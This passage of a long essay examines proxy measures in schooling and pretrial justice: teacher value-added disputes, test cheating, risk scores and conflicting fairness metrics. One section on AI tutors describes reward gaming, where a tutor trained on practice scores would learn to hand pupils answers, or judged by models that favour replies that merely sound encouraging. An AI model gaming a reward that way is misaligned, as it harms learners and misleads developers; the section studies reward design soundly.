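These effects are small for each child but add up across a class. Chetty and colleagues use a slightly more cautious estimate of 1.34 per cent and assume that it holds for a pupil's entire career. They calculate that the better teacher adds about $39,000 to each pupil's lifetime income. The present value at age 12 is about $7,000, because most of the money comes decades later.

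The size of the earnings effect also suggests that teachers did more than drill pupils for the test. The better teacher raises test scores by 0.13 standard deviations. Among similar pupils, a full standard deviation goes with 12 per cent higher earnings, so we would expect the teacher to raise earnings by about 1.6 per cent, close to the effect Chetty and colleagues found. If the teachers had only drilled their pupils, the extra points should have been worth less in adult life than points gained in other ways.

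Other short-term measures could have misled the researchers. Pupils of better teachers earned less than others at the start of their twenties, because more of them were still studying, and only moved ahead at 23. The teachers' effect on test scores faded rapidly in later grades, even though an effect on earnings appeared more than a decade later. A district that judged its teachers by pupils' scores over the next few years, or by their first earnings, could have concluded that good teaching makes no lasting difference.

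Chetty and colleagues then estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 per cent for value-added with an average one would raise the present value of pupils' lifetime incomes by about $250,000 per classroom. That figure assumes the district knows who the bottom 5 per cent are. If it relies on estimates from three years of scores, the gain falls to about $185,000 because the estimates are noisy. Large mistakes are rare, though. Only about 3 per cent of the primary school maths teachers whose estimates fall in the bottom 5 per cent are truly better than the median.

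Paying bonuses to keep the best teachers looks less attractive. Most of the money would go to teachers who would have stayed anyway, so the gains are only slightly larger than the costs. This policy yields far less than the other, even though both use the same measure.

### The dispute over bias

The accuracy of these numbers depends partly on how much of a teacher's value-added is due to teaching. Chetty and colleagues also used job changes to test this in a companion paper. When the average value-added of a grade's teachers rose by one point, the grade's test scores rose by about 0.96 points, so hardly any of the measured difference between teachers seemed to come from their pupils. Rothstein repeated the test with records from North Carolina and found a rise of 1.03 points.

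Rothstein then tested whether changes in a grade's average value-added predicted its pupils' scores from the year before. The relationship should be zero, because a fifth-grade teacher who arrives in September can't have affected the scores her pupils got in fourth grade the previous spring. He found that when average value-added rose by one point, the prior-year scores were 0.144 points higher. Grades that gained better teachers seemed to be gaining better-prepared pupils at the same time, which would make the teachers look more effective than they were.

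After adjusting for this, and for classrooms that the original method had left out, Rothstein estimates the figure at about 0.85. If the kind of pupils a teacher gets is unrelated to how good the teacher is, 85 per cent of the lasting variation in value-added comes from teaching and 15 per cent from the pupils. The pupils' part is then about 18 per cent as large as the teaching part, but it could be nearly 35 per cent as large if better teachers tend to get harder classes. Rothstein estimates that even in a favourable case, about a quarter of teachers would be misclassified. He adds that teachers would have a reason to refuse classes likely to lower their scores.

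He has stronger doubts about the later-life results. North Carolina's data had no tax records, so he looked at outcomes such as whether pupils planned to go to college. With the original method, a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation higher raised the share of pupils planning to go to college by 0.60 percentage points. When he also controlled for differences between teachers' classes, the effect fell to 0.36 points. In the comparison based on job changes, none of his adjusted effects differed significantly from zero. He concludes that value-added may be a much weaker guide to long-term effects than Chetty and colleagues claim, and perhaps no guide at all.

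In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, a reply to Rothstein, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argue that his check was faulty because researchers calculate value-added from past test scores, so some scores can appear on both sides of the comparison. The clearest case is a teacher who moves up a grade with her pupils, since one lucky year raises both her value-added and their earlier scores. When the three researchers left out teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the link between value-added and earlier scores in the New York data fell from 0.171 to 0.052, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

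Rothstein had anticipated part of this answer. When he replaced the earlier scores with predictions based only on family background, such as race and free meals, he found a similar link, which shared test data can't explain. Chetty and colleagues respond that they found no such link with parents' income in New York, and that adjusting for background in North Carolina changed the main result by only 3.5 percentage points. They say the North Carolina comparison of later-life outcomes was too imprecise to settle anything. Its results are compatible with no effect, but also with a larger effect than the one in New York.

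The argument also came before a court in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over the state's job protections for teachers, in which Chetty gave expert evidence and Rothstein testified for the defence.

The two sides disagree less about the amount of bias than their language suggests. Chetty and colleagues note that by every estimate, including Rothstein's and another from Los Angeles, teaching accounts for at least 86 per cent of the differences in value-added. Whether the true figure is 86 or 96 per cent hardly matters to a district that wants to know if replacing its lowest-rated teachers would help pupils on average, because a bias of 10 per cent reduces the expected gain by only 10 per cent. But a teacher who is about to lose her job needs to know how wrong her own estimate might be, and Chetty and colleagues accept that their method doesn't measure this.

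The evidence about later life is less secure. Two different comparisons in New York produced nearly the same estimate of the effect on college attendance, though Rothstein disputes both. The earnings estimate relies only on the comparison across classrooms, which requires an assumption that Chetty and colleagues call very strong. The effect on college attendance therefore deserves more confidence than the dollar figures that usually appear in headlines.

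### What a different measure would find

A district that uses value-added has to choose which tests to base it on, and that choice can change which teachers rank highest.

*The Sensitivity of Value-Added Teacher Effect Estimates to Different Mathematics Achievement Measures* compares teachers' value-added estimates from two parts of a single maths test, using several statistical models. The estimates changed much more between the two parts of the test than between models. Much of the technical literature is about which model to use, but deciding what counts as mathematics may matter more.

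John Papay found the same kind of problem in *Different Tests, Different Answers* (2011), which compared three reading tests from one urban district. Teachers who ranked highly on one test often ranked much lower on another. If the district had paid bonuses for high value-added, the choice of test would have changed who received many of them. The content of the tests explained little of this. Measurement error mattered more, and so did the timing of the tests, because a gain measured from one autumn to the next includes the summer, when the teacher wasn't teaching. Two respectable reading tests are therefore not decision-equivalent to each other, so they can't both be decision-equivalent to good teaching.

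Better reading tests would still measure only reading. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their estimates as a lower bound on how much teachers differ in their effect on earnings. Some teachers may improve pupils' prospects without raising their scores, and a study that judges teachers by test scores will miss them.

In a paper published in its final form in 2018, Jackson looked for those teachers using records on 573,963 ninth graders, aged about 14 or 15, in 872 North Carolina schools. For each pupil he built a behaviour index from four things that schools already record. The index rises with course grades and with moving up to tenth grade on time, and falls with absences and suspensions. He treats these as signs of skills such as self-restraint and motivation, which standardised tests measure poorly. He then calculated each teacher's value-added separately for test scores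 and for the behaviour index.

Teachers' value-added for test scores and for behaviour had a correlation of only 0.22. If both follow a bell curve, about 57 per cent of teachers in the top half for test scores would also be in the top half for behaviour, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A school that hired teachers by their test-score results would therefore do little better than chance at finding those who are good at improving behaviour.

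Improving pupils' behaviour did more to help them finish school than raising their test scores. About 82 per cent of the pupils graduated. A teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased a pupil's chance of graduating by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 1.47 points for a teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour. Jackson found similar patterns for dropping out, taking the SAT (a college entrance test) and planning to go to college. Using both measures, he could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' effects on graduation as he could with test scores alone.

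The behaviour index may have an advantage in predicting graduation because two of its ingredients are close to being early stages of graduation. Pupils need passing grades to graduate, and a pupil who repeats ninth grade is already behind schedule. A teacher who marks generously could also raise the index without teaching anyone anything. To address this, Jackson uses pupils' grades from tenth grade, when they have other teachers, and the pattern holds. The overlap with graduation is harder to remove, and it is a reason for caution about the twelvefold difference, but it doesn't explain why the two kinds of value-added are so weakly related.

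Jackson warns against using his behaviour index to evaluate teachers. Teachers assign the grades it includes and have some influence over whether a pupil is suspended, so if their pay depended on the index, they could quickly raise it without any change in their pupils. The index may therefore be a worse basis for pay than test scores, even though it fits the goal better. A district that used both would also have to decide how much weight to give each.

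Schools also use predictions of later outcomes to find pupils who need help. This avoids judging teachers, but a school may be able to predict who will drop out and still have nothing to offer them. Liu and colleagues describe Wisconsin's early-warning system, which predicts which pupils will drop out. An observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on how pupils did. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising scheme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Because the scheme combined predictions with advising, the trial doesn't show how much the predictions contributed by themselves.

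### When scores carry stakes

Nearly all the evidence for value-added comes from analyzing past scores. Chetty and colleagues say that value-added could be useful for evaluating teachers, provided it doesn't become a much worse guide to long-term effects once districts use it that way. Goodhart's law gives some reason to expect that it would become one.

The crudest way to raise test scores without improving learning is to cheat, and Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) found evidence of teachers doing so in Chicago's public schools. When a teacher alters answer sheets, several pupils may have the same run of answers to a block of difficult questions. Their scores also tend to jump in one year and collapse in the next, because they haven't learned enough to sustain the higher scores. Jacob and Levitt found that these two signs usually went together, and that fairly small changes in incentives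 made cheating noticeably more common.

A jump in test scores followed by a fall suggests cheating only if the fall is unusually steep, because the effects of honest teachers fade too. Chetty and colleagues applied Jacob and Levitt's measure to New York classrooms. In the most suspicious 5 per cent, scores rose by an average of 0.47 standard deviations and then fell by 0.42 the following year.

These classrooms were especially common among the teachers with the highest value-added, so Chetty and colleagues left the top 1 per cent of teachers out of their main analysis. Including them lowers the estimated long-term effects of value-added by between 10 and 30 per cent, while leaving out the bottom 1 per cent makes almost no difference. These top teachers also had very little effect on their pupils' later lives, as one would expect if some of the gains were fake.

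This result complicates any plan to reward outstanding teachers. Higher value-added went with better outcomes in adulthood across most of its range, but the relationship broke down at the very top, where a prize for the best teacher in the city would go. The problem would be smaller for a district looking for its weakest teachers, at least in data from a period before teachers' jobs depended on their scores. Once a low score can end a career, teachers near the bottom have the strongest reason to cheat, and the New York data don't show how reliable the measure would be then.

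Most responses to pressure are milder than forgery. A teacher can spend the spring on practice papers or, as Rothstein suggests, avoid the classes that would lower her score. Neither breaks a rule or leaves a suspicious pattern of answers that a researcher could find.

### Rewards for AI tutors

Developers of AI tutors face the same problem as head teachers, but they rely more heavily on the measure they choose. A school might look at a teacher's value-added once a year and weigh it against what colleagues say about her. A tutor trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts towards whatever earns a higher reward, needs a score for every practice conversation and learns only from those scores. The developers therefore have to decide what counts as good teaching before any pupil has sat an exam.

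*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), shows a flaw in the most tempting score, which is whether pupils get their exercises right. They ran an experiment in maths lessons at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version instructed to give hints and withhold answers, and some with only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam on the same material without help.

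Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did better than the book group in practice but worse in the exam. Those who used the hint-giving version did better still in practice, but about the same as the book group in the exam. Practice scores alone would have suggested that both chatbots were clearly better than books, even though neither improved exam results. Many pupils had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, which helped them finish the exercises.

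The exam is also only a proxy, and pupils took it soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show what they remembered a year later. But it is enough to rule out practice scores as a reward, because a tutor trained on them would learn to give pupils the solution.

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to train a language model as a maths tutor with a better reward. The tutor talks to a second language model that plays the pupil and then tries the problem again several times. The first part of the reward is the share of those attempts that are correct. Other language models read the conversation and judge whether the tutor taught properly, which includes not giving away the answer. If the tutor fails that check, the reward falls by a fixed amount.

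The size of the penalty for giving away the answer can determine which kind of tutoring the training favours. Suppose a tutor that gives the answer gets its simulated pupil to a success rate of 0.95, while one that gives hints gets 0.60. With a penalty of 0.5, the first tutor earns 0.45 and the second 0.60, so training favours hints. With a penalty of 0.2, the first earns 0.75, so training favours giving the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues let developers adjust the penalty, and found that this let them trade the pupil's success against better teaching behaviour. They don't claim to know the correct setting, and it is hard to see how anyone could find it from the simulated conversations alone.

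Alexander Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) chose a related target in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. They generated several possible replies for each point in a tutoring conversation and scored them in two ways. One model predicted how likely the pupil was to answer the next question correctly after each reply, and another marked the reply against a list of good teaching practices. They then trained the tutor to prefer the higher-scoring replies. (Strictly speaking, this method learns from pairs of better and worse replies instead of trial and error, but the scores do the same job as a reward.)

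Both projects reward something closer to teaching than a correct exercise is, but they do so by adding more proxies, each with its own weakness. A language model playing a pupil has already been trained on huge amounts of text, including school mathematics, so a hint that helps it may not help a real child. A model that judges teaching may approve of replies that merely sound patient and encouraging. The projects also measure success within the same conversation, on the problem the tutor has just been discussing or on the next question. In Bastani's experiment, the pupils who had relied on the chatbot also seemed to be doing fine at that stage.

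## Justice: rearrest, court appearance and measures of fairness

A school that relies on test scores has a score for every pupil, but a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial learns much less from past decisions. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved after release, so the court never learns whether jail was necessary.

On a typical day, American jails hold about 470,000 people who have not been convicted. According to Liu and colleagues, a judge can release a defendant without conditions, release them with conditions such as supervision, set cash bail (a sum the defendant must pay to get out), or detain them. More than 60 per cent of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses risk assessment tools, which predict how defendants will behave if released.

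### What a just decision involves

The Data Collaborative for Justice (2024), a research centre in New York, lists the main goals of that state's recent bail reform. Legislators wanted to detain fewer people who are still presumed innocent and entitled to due process (roughly, a fair procedure). They also wanted to reduce the disadvantage of defendants who can't afford bail, shrink racial disparities and keep the public safe. These goals can conflict. Holding a man for three months protects the public if he would otherwise have committed a robbery, but he may lose his job even if he wouldn't have. People disagree about how many such men it is worth holding to prevent one robbery.

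The data cover only part of what justice involves. Dozens of jurisdictions give judges a tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which predicts three events. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) defines them for a trial in Utah. Failure to appear means the court issued a warrant because the defendant missed a required date. New criminal activity means police arrested or cited the defendant for an offence that can lead to jail, and new violent criminal activity is the same for violent offences. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the first two risks from 1 to 6 and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation.

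| What people want from the decision | Nearest record | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | New arrests | Unsolved and unreported crimes, and arrests of innocent people |
| A trial that goes ahead | Warrants for missed court dates | Whether the defendant fled or missed a bus |
| Liberty | Days in jail | What those days cost the defendant |
| Equal treatment | Release and error rates by race | Which of these rates ought to be equal |
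| A fair hearing | No outcome records it | All of it |

The last row differs from the others because a fair hearing is part of how the judge reaches the decision, not a result of it. Suppose two courts release the same people, who then behave in the same way. In one court, the judge hears from each defendant and a lawyer before deciding. In the other, a clerk copies the decision from a printout. Every outcome measure would be the same for both courts, even with a more accurate measure of crime. An observer could record whether each defendant got to speak, but that would be a measure of procedure, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the outcomes.

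Real courts differ in this respect. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, the judge makes the first decision about release from files alone. The files contain the charges, a paragraph or two in which a police officer describes the arrest under oath, and any criminal history the judge looks up. Neither the defendant nor any lawyer speaks. Rearrest and attendance figures can't show whether this procedure is acceptable.

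### Outcomes only for the people released

Even the outcomes that courts record are missing for many defendants. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 7 of them fail to appear. That 10 per cent rate is a poor guide to the other 30, because the judge jailed the defendants who seemed riskier. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The same problem ended the coeliac project, whose records contained test results only for patients who already looked ill.

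A model can't fully correct for this by comparing people with similar records, because judges also know things that the records leave out. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes such unobserved information in its account of how proxy labels go wrong. For example, two young men may have identical records, but one man's mother comes to court and promises to drive him to his trial, so the judge releases him and jails the other. If the released man turns up, a model trained on the records learns only that a man with this history did so, and predicts that the jailed man would have too.

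In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) worked around part of the problem. Using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, they trained a model to predict failure to appear, the only risk state law told judges to consider. They could compare the model with the judges because courts assign cases to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others.

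Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and have the model choose the 10 riskiest to jail. The other 80 were actually released, so whether they appeared in court is on record, and nobody has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved. If 9 of these 80 failed to appear, compared with 12 of the 80 the strict judge released, then the model chose better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

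Kleinberg and colleagues also ran a policy simulation for the whole city, which required some assumptions about the jailed defendants. Following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear, the outcome the model predicts.

Because its target is so narrow, the model might look better than the judges only because it ignores their other aims. A judge might jail a man who would certainly come to court but might attack someone first. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by checking how the model's choices would affect outcomes it wasn't trained to predict. Every category of crime would have fallen, including violent crime, and the gains were still available when they required the model to reduce racial disparities as well.

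This is good evidence that concern about violence or racial inequality doesn't explain the judges' poorer results. But the test works only for aims that can be measured in the data. A judge may release a risky defendant because she is the only carer for two small children. Following the model would mean jailing her. The simulation would count that as an improvement, and the court's records wouldn't show that the children had lost their carer. The figures are also simulated, since no judge released or jailed anyone on the model's advice.

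### What judges did with a score

Randomised trials can show what happens when real judges see a prediction. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received the PSA in a random selection of cases. A judge can err by releasing without bail someone who then gets into trouble, or by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Courts can't observe the second kind of mistake, but randomisation lets researchers measure how the number of such mistakes changes when judges receive the PSA.

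Suppose researchers divide 2,000 cases at random into two equal groups. Without the score, judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants without bail, and 100 of them get into trouble. With the score, judges release 720, and 95 get into trouble. Harmful releases have fallen by 5, which anyone can count. Nobody knows how many defendants would behave well if released, but the number, U, should be about the same in both groups. Judges released 600 of these people without the score and 625 with it. They therefore required needless bail from U − 600 people in one group and U − 625 in the other, a reduction of 25 whatever U may be. (The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.)

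In the real trial, judges followed the score's recommendations slightly more often when they saw them, by about 5.6 percentage points, but their overall rate of mistakes stayed the same. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the recommendations alone would have tended to do worse than the judges, mostly because they would have required bail from more people who didn't need it.

These results do not necessarily contradict those from New York, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges who jailed the same share of defendants. In Dane County, the recommendations called for cash bail in about 37 per cent of the cases that judges decided without the score, while the judges imposed it in about 25 per cent. A formula with a stricter cut-off will require bail from more harmless people even if it ranks defendants well. The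 PSA is also much simpler than the New York model. The trial is therefore evidence against these particular recommendations, but weaker evidence about how well a score could rank defendants.

Imai and colleagues report a larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, in which judges were harsher than the recommendations. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the score, judges imposed cash bail where the PSA favoured release. When judges could see the recommendation, this share fell to 46.1 per cent. Adding up the cases in each group shows that judges released about 18 per cent of defendants without cash bail when they had no score, and about 24 per cent when they had one.

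Across the different kinds of case, the combined rearrest rate over two years was about 16 per cent without the score and 17 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The score seems to have led to more releases with no clear increase in rearrests. "Release" here means only that the judge didn't require cash bail. Some of these defendants stayed in jail for other reasons, and some of those who had to pay bail got out quickly.

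Rearrest as a measure also favours detention. Under the study's definitions, nobody can commit a new offence or miss court while in jail, so a court that jailed every defendant until trial would record no new offences or missed appearances during that period. A designer who wants a model to account for liberty has to include the harm of detention separately.

People who return to court also complicate these trials. If a score affects whether someone is arrested again, it also affects who appears in later cases, so those cases are no longer a fair comparison. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) develops a method to handle this in Dane County, whereas Imai and colleagues count only each person's first arrest during the study. The choice of judges may also matter. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane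 County records to simulate judges with various biases and examines how those biases change the estimated effect of a score on decisions.

The length of the follow-up can reverse a result. When the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) studied New York's bail reform, the signs of increased rearrest were among people already at high risk. After two years, rearrest tended to be lower on every measure, and felony rearrest had fallen significantly in the whole population. An official who stopped counting rearrests when the trials ended could have missed this, much as a district that looked only at pupils' first earnings would have underestimated good teachers.

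Imai and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that risk scores predict what will happen if the judge does nothing. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 per cent chance of rearrest without bail. Bail would reduce the first defendant's chance to 10 per cent but make no difference to the second's. They get the same score, although bail protects the public only in the first case. The phone company that predicts which customers will leave, but not which ones a discount would keep, has the same problem.

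The alternative they propose, a triage score, accounts for what would happen under each decision. With or without bail, some defendants would stay out of trouble and others would be rearrested. Bail would prevent some of the rest from offending, but it might cause someone who loses a job while in jail to offend. A triage score assigns a value to each decision in each of these cases, so needless detention can count as a harm in itself. Someone still has to choose those values, and estimating the effect of bail requires strong evidence about why judges imposed it. In the Utah study, unusually, the researchers could see the files the judges saw.

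### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Public safety depends on the crimes people commit, but courts record arrests. If police caught exactly half of all offenders, whoever and wherever they were, rearrest would understate offending but still rank defendants correctly, so using it would often lead to the same decisions as using the real goal. The ranking goes wrong when some offenders are more likely to be caught than others.

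Police have a lot of discretion over drug and traffic offences, and ample evidence shows that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for them. Many researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violence as a proxy for offending. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) summarise the case for this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*: police have less choice about whether to arrest a violent offender, and the racial mix of offenders whom victims describe roughly matches that of people arrested.

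Fogliato and colleagues tested this idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
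| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

In Tennessee, simple assaults by Black offenders led to arrest at a much lower rate than those by white offenders, the opposite of what people usually expect. Much of this gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville, though police in each city arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. About half of the state's recorded simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, against only 5 per cent of those by white offenders, so Memphis's low arrest rate mainly lowers the statewide rate for Black offenders.

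Suppose two men each have a 40 per cent chance of committing a simple assault that comes to the attention of the police. At these arrest rates, the man in Memphis has about a 10 per cent chance of arrest and the man in Nashville about 22 per cent. A score that predicted arrest perfectly would rate the Nashville man as about twice the risk, although both men are equally likely to commit the assault.

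Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who have learned to distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out unreported crimes, so the true share of offences that lead to an arrest is probably lower than the share in the table.

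The type of offence affects how accurately rearrest measures reoffending at least as much as race does. A murderer is almost three times as likely to face arrest as a rapist, so a score trained on rearrest will seriously underestimate the risk from sex offenders. A single adjustment for race can't correct the rearrest data, because rearrest for any offence may overstate Black defendants' offending where drug policing is heavy, while rearrest for assault may understate it. In healthcare, by contrast, one well-known model that used spending as a proxy for need consistently underestimated the needs of Black patients.

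In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) review the large literature on race and arrest. Arrest is known to be a flawed measure of crime, but they point out that few researchers have tried to measure how much this biases risk scores. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) propose doing so by estimating how many offences are missing from arrest records. This is better than assuming that arrests equal crimes, but the estimate needs evidence from outside those records.

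Another check is whether a score predicts something other than its intended outcome. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a statistical test that compares a model's errors on the intended outcome with its errors on one it should not predict, such as race. If the model predicts race as well as it predicts the intended outcome, nobody should trust it. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a score that predicts rearrest much better than it predicts race could still get some of its accuracy from where the police patrol.

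In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion. She doesn't think returning to unaided judges would solve this, because they also predict the future from an unequal past. She proposes being clearer about which risks matter and changing how the justice system responds to them. A wrong prediction that someone will miss a hearing does less harm if the court sends a reminder or arranges transport than if it jails them.

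### Why fairness measures conflict

Even if arrests were a perfect record of crime, a designer who wanted to treat groups equally would still have to decide what should be equal. This question became famous through COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in Broward County, Florida. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who faced no new charge, COMPAS had labelled a much larger share of Black people than white people as high-risk. The tool's developer and some independent researchers replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both races (Center for Court Innovation, *Beyond The Algorithm*, 2019). *Reprogramming Fairness*, a law journal article, concludes that both claims were true.

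Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in 2017 why the two kinds of fairness pull apart. Her result relies on four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group whom police rearrest.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk whom police rearrest.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had labelled low-risk.
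- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people without a rearrest whom the tool had labelled high-risk.

They always satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N, police rearrest pN, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pN of them as high-risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, so multiplying the number of correct labels by this ratio gives the number of incorrect ones. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who were not rearrested gives the false positive rate.

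Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Group with base rate 0.5 | Group with base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and labelled high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Not rearrested but labelled high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are right (PPV) | 70% | 70% |
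| Share of rearrests missed (FNR) | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = about 13% |

People labeled high-risk are rearrested at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of rearrests in each. But among people who would not be rearrested, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in the second.

The designer can equalise the false positive rates only by missing more rearrests in one group or by letting the PPV differ between groups. If both groups are to have a PPV of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 13 per cent, the tool has to miss 70 per cent of the rearrests in the first group. If both groups are to have false positive and false negative rates of 30 per cent, the PPV in the second group falls to 50 per cent, so a judge should give a high-risk label less weight for that group. The conflict disappears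 if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, but neither is likely.

ProPublica's figures follow this pattern. About 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested within two years. Among those labelled medium or high risk, the shares were fairly close, at 63 and 59 per cent, but the false positive rate was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. The different base rates explain only part of this gap, because COMPAS also missed 48 per cent of white defendants' rearrests and only 28 per cent of Black defendants'. If it had missed 28 per cent in both groups, the equation would give a white false positive rate of about 32 per cent, still well below 45.

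Which measure of fairness matters most depends partly on a person's role in the case. A judge interpreting a label wants it to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about the chance of getting the wrong label. Neither concern rests on a statistical mistake, so this is one of the disputes that Jacobs and Wallach describe as disagreements about what fairness is.

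Designers still have to choose which measures of fairness to use. The team behind New York City's newer release assessment, which used more than 1.6 million past cases, compared how often the tool recommended release for each racial group. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural design organisation that worked on the tool, the team also compared false positive rates, counting as a false positive anyone rated high-risk who came back for every court date. Because the tool predicts only court attendance, this definition avoids using arrest as a measure, but the score also leaves out public safety.

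Where a tool does predict rearrest, flaws in arrest data also affect the measures of its fairness. A man who commits a robbery but is not arrested counts as a false positive if the tool labelled him high-risk. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a score can meet a fairness standard for rearrest and fail the same standard for actual offending. Equalising error rates for rearrest may therefore make the error rates for actual offending less equal.

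### Comparing policies without a full theory of justice

None of this settles whether a county should keep its current bail system. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that people can often choose between two imperfect arrangements without first agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be, just as they don't need to know that Everest is the tallest mountain to decide whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Denali.

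He also argues that such a description isn't enough. Arrangements can fall short of the ideal in different ways, and the one that most resembles it may not be the best. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture has more in common with red.

Sen accepts that some pairs of options may be impossible to rank. In his best-known example, three children want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Each has a serious claim, and reasonable people may never agree on who should get it. But they can still agree on other comparisons, for example that any of the three should have the flute before someone who would break it.

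For bail, this means looking for changes that are improvements under every reasonable weighting of the aims. If one policy leads to less crime, less jail and smaller racial disparities than another, people who disagree about how much each of these matters can still agree to adopt it. But they would disagree about a policy that reduces jail and increases crime. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation is useful because it suggests that a city could improve on one aim without doing worse on the others that were recorded, so nobody would have to decide how many days in jail are worth one prevented crime.

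The argument works only if the list of aims is complete, and a fair hearing may be missing from it. In principle, Sen's idea of a comprehensive outcome addresses this, because it includes how people arrived at the final state of affairs as well as the state itself. On that view, a release after a proper hearing and a release based on a printout are different outcomes. But a model can include the difference only if someone records it and decides how much it matters.

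In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus accepts part of Sen's case. He agrees that if each reform contributed to justice independently, a society could reach the best arrangement by repeatedly choosing the better of the nearby options, without ever having to describe that arrangement. But he objects that institutions affect one another. He compares the possible arrangements to a rugged landscape, where a walker who only goes uphill may get stuck on a small hill with a mountain in the distance.

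Suppose a county's bail system rates 50 out of 100 for justice. Lowering bail amounts would raise this to 55. Abolishing cash bail would reduce it to 42, because judges who can't set bail would jail more people outright. Strict limits on detention would reduce it to 48, because judges who can't detain people would set bail that nobody could pay. Abolishing cash bail and limiting detention together would raise it to 75, because judges could no longer substitute one for the other. A county that makes one change at a time, and only when it helps, would lower bail amounts and stop at 55, never reaching 75 even if it measured every step correctly.

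Gaus argues against heading straight for the ideal, because people know much more about arrangements similar to their own than about distant ones. The 75 in the example would therefore be a guess, and anyone who gives up a sure improvement for it might end up with 42. This is the tyranny in his title. He thinks societies do better when people with different ideas of justice can try out different arrangements and learn from one another.

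A model trained in a county that relies on cash bail predicts how defendants behave under cash bail, and may be badly wrong about a system without it. Evidence from elsewhere can help, but it is hard to interpret when several reforms happen together. New Jersey gave risk scores a central role when it overhauled its bail system in 2017. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has fallen sharply since, but warn that the effect of the risk tools is difficult to separate from that of the wider reforms. If Gaus is right about how institutions interact, the scores may have no fixed effect that another state could expect to reproduce.

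## Health: spending for need, and test results for survival

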